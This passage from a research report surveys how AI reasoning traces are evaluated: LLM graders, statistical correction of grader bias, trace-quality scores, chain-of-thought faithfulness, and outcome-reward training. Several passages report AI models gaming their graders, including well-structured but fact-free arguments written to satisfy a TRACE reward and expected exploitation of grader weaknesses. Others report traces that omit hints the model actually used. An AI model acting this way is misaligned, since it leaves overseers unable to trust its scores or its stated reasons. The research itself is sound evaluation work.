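VERA's AUC was 0.64 to 0.72 on the four groups of tasks, compared with 0.57 to 0.68 for the best of six other graders on each group. The search made the biggest difference. Without it, the AUC on tasks from real software projects fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Some of the search's benefit may come from finding published solutions, since the tasks are public. VERA ran on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model, so it would probably do better with a current one. Even at 0.72, the grader would rank a faulty trace above a sound one more than a quarter of the time.

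### Training a grader on experts' ratings

Prompts and references don't help much when there is no agreed answer, as with the philosophical critiques in LMCA. In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reported that fairly few expert ratings can improve a grader for such texts. The researchers trained the model Qwen 3.6-27B to output a single digit from 0 to 9 without writing out its reasoning. The rating is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If it puts 60% on 2 and 40% on 3, the rating is 2.4.

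The researchers trained the model to match a bell curve around the expert's rating, which penalized near misses less than distant ones. If they had trained it only to match the rating on average, the model could have expressed a 5 as an even split between 1 and 9.

They repeated the training on five different splits of the data, and each time the trained model ranked unseen critiques better than the untrained one. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that reasoned in writing. Most of the gain was on weak critiques. Before training, the model gave top marks to 29% of the weakest model-written critiques, and after training it gave them to none.

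A longer run on one division, with only 262 critiques for training, reduced the ranking error from 0.111 to 0.053. This is promising, but Emery Cooper gave most of the LMCA ratings, so the result mainly shows that a model can learn to predict her judgement. The grader also outputs only a single digit, without reasons, so an expert who disagrees with it can't find out what it missed.

The researchers hope to use such graders to train models that write better arguments, and they expect those models to exploit the graders' weaknesses. A test on existing critiques can't rule this out, because nobody wrote those critiques to fool this grader. Experts would have to rate new samples during training.

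### Correcting an automated score with a small expert sample

Even a biased grader can be useful if evaluators measure its bias. Suppose a grader passes 80% of all the traces in a study. Experts read a random sample of them and pass 70%, while the grader passes 82% of the same sample. The grader is therefore about 12 percentage points too lenient, and the corrected figure is 68%:

*corrected rate* = *grader's rate on all traces* − (*grader's rate on the sample* − *experts' rate on the sample*) = 80 − (82 − 70) = 68

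Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it gives the right figure on average, however biased the grader is. The correction can also raise a score. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader passed 62.1% of legal answers and human raters passed 72.0%, partly because the grader rejected answers that were correct but short on detail. If that grader passed 60% of a larger set, the corrected figure would be 69.9%.

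An older method uses the grader's error rates instead. Suppose the experts read 100 traces in the first example, and the grader passed 68 of the 70 traces the experts passed and 14 of the 30 they failed. A grader with these error rates would pass 80% of all traces if the true pass rate were about 66%, so 66% is the method's estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that the simple subtraction is more precise in large samples.

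### How much expert time the correction saves

How much the grader reduces the number of traces experts must read depends on how often it is wrong about individual traces. Suppose there are 2,000 traces, the experts read 200, and the grader wrongly passes 14% and wrongly fails 2%. The corrected figure then has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Without the grader, the 200 expert ratings would give a margin of 6.4 points, and the experts would have to read about 270 traces, only 70 more, to match the corrected figure. If the grader wrongly passed 4% and still wrongly failed 2%, the margin would be just under 4 points, and the experts would have to read more than 500 traces to match it without the grader.

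A poor grader can make the corrected figure less precise than the experts' ratings alone. This would happen if the grader disagreed with the experts on 30% of traces, equally often in each direction. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the grader's scores by a weight. With a weight of 0.5, the corrected figure in the first example becomes 0.5 × 80 + (70 − 0.5 × 82) = 69. A weight of 0 leaves only the experts' ratings, so evaluators who choose the weight well should do no worse than with the experts alone.

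If the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, as may happen with new models, no correction of this kind can cut the number of expert ratings needed by more than half.

### What the sample must be like

The experts have to read a random sample of the traces that the final figure describes. If they read only short traces, or only those the grader flagged, the grader's bias on the sample may differ from its bias on the rest. Evaluators can sample one group more heavily, such as traces with right answers, as long as they sample at random within each group, correct each group's figure separately and weight the results by each group's share of all traces.

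Evaluators must also use the same model version, prompt and cut-off for the expert-rated sample and the rest. They must not adjust the prompt after seeing the experts' ratings, because a grader tuned to the sample would seem less biased than it is. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, adds that the margin of error holds only if evaluators fix the sample size in advance. If they keep adding expert ratings until the result looks good, the margin will be too narrow. If a study has several solutions to each question, evaluators should sample and analyse whole questions rather than individual solutions.

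Each model under test needs its own correction. Suppose a grader passes 80% of the traces from each of two models but is 12 points too lenient with one and 4 points too lenient with the other. The corrected figures are 68% and 76%, but a shared correction would still show the models as equal. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), which corrected the results of a program that extracts final answers, calculated a separate correction for each combination of model, task and set-up. Separate corrections multiply the experts' work. At 200 readings per model, ten models require 2,000.

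The correction adjusts only the average. In the first example, evaluators learn that about 68% of the traces would satisfy the experts, but not which of the passed traces are faulty. Anyone relying on a particular derivation or treatment plan still needs an expert to read it.

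## What a trace score says about the model

A trace score describes a set of texts, but evaluators usually want to know about the model that wrote them, such as whether it will do well on new problems, how it finds its answers, or whether training has improved its reasoning. They can't answer any of these questions from the score alone.

### Predicting performance on new problems

It seems reasonable to expect that models whose written reasoning is better get more answers right. For example, when experts in Marcoci and colleagues' study compared two arguments, they usually chose the one with the more accurate answer.

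Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, looked for this link using a program that doesn't check whether a step is true, only how the argument is put together. A small language model labels each sentence with one or more of eight roles. Six come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's theory of argument, including claim, evidence and qualifier (a hedge). The other two cover sentences in which the model monitors its progress or evaluates its own reasoning. The score has two parts:

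*TRACE* = 0.7 × *state validity* + 0.3 × *transition coherence*

State validity is the average of the sentence scores. A plain claim scores 1 and a hedged claim 0.5. Transition coherence depends on the order of the roles. Moving from evidence to a claim is good, and moving from one hedge to another is bad:

*transition coherence* = ((*good* − *bad*) ÷ *all transitions* + 1) ÷ 2

Suppose a model writes, "The tank holds 240 litres and is a quarter full. It therefore contains 80 litres. That figure is right." If the program labels these sentences evidence, claim and evaluation, each scores 1 and both transitions are good, so the total is 1, the maximum. But the tank actually contains 60 litres. A model that wrote "perhaps it contains 60 litres" instead would have a state validity of 0.83 and a total of at most 0.88, so its correct answer would score lower because it was hesitant.

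Kim and Yang scored 26,320 traces from seven models on 39 sets of questions. Across the 273 combinations of model and question set, the average score correlated at 0.74 with answer accuracy. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.91.

### Why correlation with accuracy is not enough

Question difficulty could produce much of this correlation. On hard questions, models hedge more and make more mistakes, so a score that penalises hedging will fall along with accuracy. The high correlations within single models fit this explanation, because only the questions differ within a model.

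Evaluators choosing between models need to compare them on the same questions, and there the link between TRACE score and accuracy is much less regular. Kim and Yang's published averages for the seven models give a correlation of about 0.92 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 0.32 on the AIME mathematics contest and −0.16 on the easier science questions of ARC. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1 got 92% right and gpt-oss-20b got 65%, but gpt-oss-20b had the higher TRACE score (0.623 against 0.581). Correlations among seven models are rough, but these vary too much for the overall correlation of 0.74 to be a good guide to any one test.

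Some of the correlation also comes from how the researchers chose the scoring method. They tried every possible set of good and bad transitions and kept the one whose scores correlated best with accuracy. A fair test would use models and questions that they had not used to make that choice.

Even a fairly tested correlation with accuracy doesn't show that a score adds information. Evaluators who can calculate the correlation already know the accuracy, and if the correlation were perfect, the trace score would be a roundabout way of reporting it. The score has to predict something that accuracy doesn't, such as accuracy on new questions. Let *T* be the trace score, *A* accuracy on the same questions and *N* accuracy on new ones. The partial correlation measures how closely *T* and *N* are related after removing what *A* explains:

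*partial correlation* = (*r*(*T*,*N*) − *r*(*T*,*A*) × *r*(*A*,*N*)) ÷ √((1 − *r*(*T*,*A*)²) × (1 − *r*(*A*,*N*)²))

Suppose *T* and *A* correlate at 0.74, and *A* and *N* at 0.8. If the trace score correlates with new accuracy at 0.6, which looks high, the partial correlation is only (0.6 − 0.592) ÷ 0.404 = 0.02, so the score adds almost nothing. If it correlates at 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.27, and the score is worth having.

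A score like TRACE could still be useful as a substitute for accuracy where no answer key exists, but the evidence is modest. Kim and Yang used TRACE to predict which of two models' responses GPT-4.1 would prefer. The predictions were right 64% of the time in mathematics, 56% in coding and 50% in creative writing, where they were no better than chance.

### Separating models with equal accuracy

*Filtered Reasoning Score* looks for differences that accuracy doesn't measure. The researchers had nine open-weight models write 16 traces for each question in six question sets, and GPT-4o-mini rated a sample of the traces. The filtered score counts only the 10% of traces in which the model was most confident, judging by the probabilities it gave to its own tokens. On a set of mathematics problems, two models tied at 63.6% accuracy, but their filtered scores were 94.0 and 77.5 out of 100.

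The gap comes from filtering traces by confidence. When the researchers sampled traces without regard to confidence, the second model scored higher, 79.5 to 74.8. The first model therefore doesn't seem to reason better in general, but its most confident traces are much better. This matters to anyone who plans to use a model's most confident output.

The researchers also report that, of 34 pairs of models within five points of each other in accuracy, 28 were further apart on the filtered score. This is weak evidence, because they picked the pairs for their small gaps in accuracy. Almost any other measure, including random numbers from 0 to 100, would separate such pairs more widely.

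A better test is whether the score predicts performance on other questions. A model's filtered score on one set of questions had an average correlation of 0.416 with its accuracy on another. But in the paper's own tables, the average correlation between accuracy on one set and accuracy on another is 0.40 when models always choose the most likely next token, and 0.61 when they choose with some randomness. So far, the filtered score hasn't been shown to predict performance on new questions better than accuracy does.

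GPT-4o-mini also saw the correct answers while rating, so the score may partly measure accuracy. It must also reflect something else, because two models with similar accuracy on their most confident traces (79.3% and 77.1%) had filtered scores of 69.7 and 88.5. The lower-scoring model, Phi-4-Reasoning, often wrote a short correct solution and then repeated for thousands of characters that it was about to produce the answer, which any reader would notice but checking the final answer wouldn't reveal.

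Trace scores are steadier than accuracy when questions are scarce, although a steady score can still measure the wrong thing. With 25 questions, a model's accuracy typically varied by about 9 points depending on which questions the researchers drew, while its unfiltered reasoning score varied by less than 4. The nine models' averages spanned 47 points on accuracy and 36 on the reasoning score, so the reasoning score separated the models more clearly relative to this variation. This is probably because a trace can earn partial marks, while an answer is either right or wrong.

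A stronger test would take many pairs of models with equal accuracy, have graders who don't know the answers score their traces, and then give both models in each pair new questions. If the model with the better trace score did better on the new questions in much more than half of the pairs, the score would add information beyond accuracy. The models should come from different families, because related models may succeed and fail together.

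### Right answers from models trained on wrong traces

A trace may not be a faithful account of how the model found its answer, though people often read it as one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems so they could control what the models learned. A typical problem gives several facts about animals and habitats, and the model has to work out how many organs a salt marsh contains. Because a program generates the problems, another program can check whether each step of a trace uses the right quantities and gets the arithmetic right. The models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations and then tested on problems with up to 23.

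The researchers trained some models on correct traces. They trained others on traces with the words in the opening sentences scrambled, or on traces from different problems.

| Traces used in training | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Accuracy, exactly 15 | Accuracy, 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
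| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None, answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

The models trained on other problems' traces never wrote a valid trace but still got 82% of the familiar problems right, mostly short ones. Always answering 0 would score about 15%. These models did slightly worse than the model that wrote no trace, so they seem to have found their answers without help from the traces they wrote.

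The scrambled traces did help. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, accuracy on 15-operation problems was 75%, compared with 25% without a trace. The scrambled part still contained the names and numbers, so the model could apparently use it as working notes that no person could follow. An expert would give such a trace a very low score even though the model relied on it.

The model trained only on correct traces also wrote faulty ones. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its right answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. Just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations contained no arithmetic or formatting error and failed only when compared with the problem. The check is strict, since it rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if that quantity happens to have the right value. But the increase suggests that evaluators can't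 assume trace quality measured on easy questions will hold on harder ones.

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports a different result from a similar experiment. Models trained on traces unrelated to their problems did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar problems. In Puduppully and colleagues' study, such models did no better on the hardest problems than a model that wrote no trace. Whether the content of training traces matters therefore seems to depend on the task.

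Neither study shows that the traces of leading models are meaningless. Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They also say that they did not measure faithfulness, and that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

### When the model needs its trace

The main reply to these doubts is that a model can't solve some problems without writing down intermediate results. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), supporters of this view see the trace on a hard task as part of the computation, so researchers should judge faithfulness task by task.

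Jia and Mu provide some of the best evidence for this. They took traces that had led to right answers, made one step wrong, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. If the model relies on its trace, the error should carry through to the answer.

| Questions | Accuracy without interference | Wrong answers after the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
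| MMLU, broad knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

These figures are for Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model. On the school problems, it ignored the planted error 94.5% of the time and carried on as if the step had been correct. A score for that step would be weak evidence of how the model got its answer.

The researchers had planted numerical errors in the school problems and mostly verbal ones elsewhere, so they also compared errors of the same type across tasks. Numerical errors led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time on a harder arithmetic task, while verbal errors did so only 6.5% of the time on the school problems. The difficulty of the task therefore seems to matter much more than the type of error. The pattern was weaker in a model trained to reason, where planted errors led to wrong answers less often.

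Some of the wrong answers may have another cause, because a model that can barely solve a problem might go wrong after any interruption, whether or not it relies on the altered step. But words from the planted error reappeared more often in continuations that ended in a wrong answer. A right answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the altered step, or it may have used what it read to notice and correct the error.

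Even a trace that the model needs may be incomplete. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes sufficiency (the trace determines the answer) from necessity (changing the trace changes the answer). A textbook derivation written after the model has reached its answer can be sufficient without being necessary. A necessary trace can still leave out something in the question that influenced the answer. The reply therefore supports reading traces on hard tasks as evidence of how the model worked, but not as a full account.

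### What the score measures if the trace is unfaithful

Even if a trace doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, its score still measures the quality of the text. That is enough when people will use the text itself, as with a proof, a worked solution for students, or the reasons given in a treatment plan.

Consistently high trace scores are also evidence that a model can write sound derivations, but they don't establish that the model uses those derivations to choose its answers.

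Faithfulness matters when someone wants to know why a model gave an answer. Suppose a hospital suspects that a model recommends cheaper treatments to older patients. If age determined the recommendation and the model then wrote a medically sound justification, an expert could fairly give that justification full marks. The hospital would learn more by changing only the patient's age and checking whether the recommendation changes.

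### Training for right answers

Developers often train reasoning models through reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, in which the model attempts a problem many times and is rewarded for the attempts that a program marks as correct. This can improve the traces too, since good reasoning leads to more right answers. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that it does under certain conditions, roughly when correct steps lead to right answers sufficiently more often than the alternatives do. If the model starts out too weak to meet these conditions, training may settle on bad steps.

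*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) used two measures to test the expectation on 40 kinds of puzzle with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) shows whether the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace off after each token *k*, make the model answer at once, and record the probability *p*ₖ that it gives to its eventual answer. They compare this with *p*, the probability after the full trace:

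*CIR* = *average over k of JS*(*p*ₖ, *p*)

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. CIR is therefore close to 0 if the model is 90% sure after the first word and still 90% sure at the end, and high if it becomes sure only near the end. But a model that makes the decisive calculation early and then checks it for several pages would get a low CIR, even though it needed the calculation.

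Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) shows whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and have GPT-4o-mini infer it twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two inferences match and 0 otherwise. A trace with false steps can still score 1, so SR doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound.

Training raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 puzzles and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. The researchers then trained the model to answer without writing a trace. On puzzles where CIR and SR were both very low after the original training, this worked about as well as training with a trace. On the others, the model that wrote traces did clearly better. Jia and Mu also found that the trace mattered little when the model could do the task without it.

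Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a model at 13 points during training of this kind. Its accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the simple classifiers they trained to detect planted reasoning mistakes from its internal activity worked about equally well throughout. The model had apparently become better at producing its best solution first, without becoming better at recognising mistakes. The 3.3-point gain is small, however, and longer training might change more.

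### Rewarding the trace as well

Yu and colleagues found two ways to stop the decline. The first was to show the model good traces before the outcome training. On eight puzzles where CIR and SR had been close to zero, 64 example traces raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy also improved. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the examples, so the study doesn't show what human experts' traces would add.

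The second approach was to reward CIR or SR directly, in addition to right answers. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could easily get the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also measured the traces with paraphrases of the question removed, and the improvement remained.

Kim and Yang used their TRACE score as a reward in training a small model on school word problems. Accuracy on new problems of that type was 74.8% before training, 77.9% after training with rewards for right answers and length, and 84.7% when they added TRACE. On the ARC science questions, which the model had not been trained on, adding TRACE raised accuracy by only two points, which may be due to chance.

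The reward for right answers was essential. With TRACE as the only reward, the traces shrank to a single claim and a little evidence. With TRACE and a reward for length, the model wrote well-structured arguments unrelated to the facts of the problem. Optimising a model against a trace grader can make its traces look better than its reasoning is.

A less obvious problem is that the traces that look best may not be the best ones to learn from. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) compares two ways of choosing among traces that all reached the right answer. One favours traces in which the model was confident about each token. The other favours traces in which the model's uncertainty varies widely overall but changes gradually from one part to the next.

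A model that didn't know how the traces had been chosen rated their quality. The researchers separately trained Qwen3-1.7B, another small model, on traces that reached the right answer, giving more weight to those each method favoured.

| How traces were favoured | Quality ratings against a random right-answer trace (wins minus losses) | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | +13.2 points | 28.1% |
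| Pattern of uncertainty | −7.7 points | 29.5% |
| All traces weighted equally | Not applicable | 27.6% |

Before training, accuracy was 25.9%. The rater preferred the traces selected by confidence, but the other method gave higher accuracy. It beat equal weighting by 1.9 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.4, and beat confidence by 1.4 points, which could be chance. A second kind of training rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, but the gain on tests it had not practised was too small to distinguish from zero.

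Gwak and Ritter warn that the ratings and the training used different questions, and that a single model did the rating. Human experts might have preferred other traces. To check whether expert scores help them choose training data, developers can train one copy of a model on the traces that experts rate highest and another on randomly chosen traces with right answers, then compare the two on new problems.
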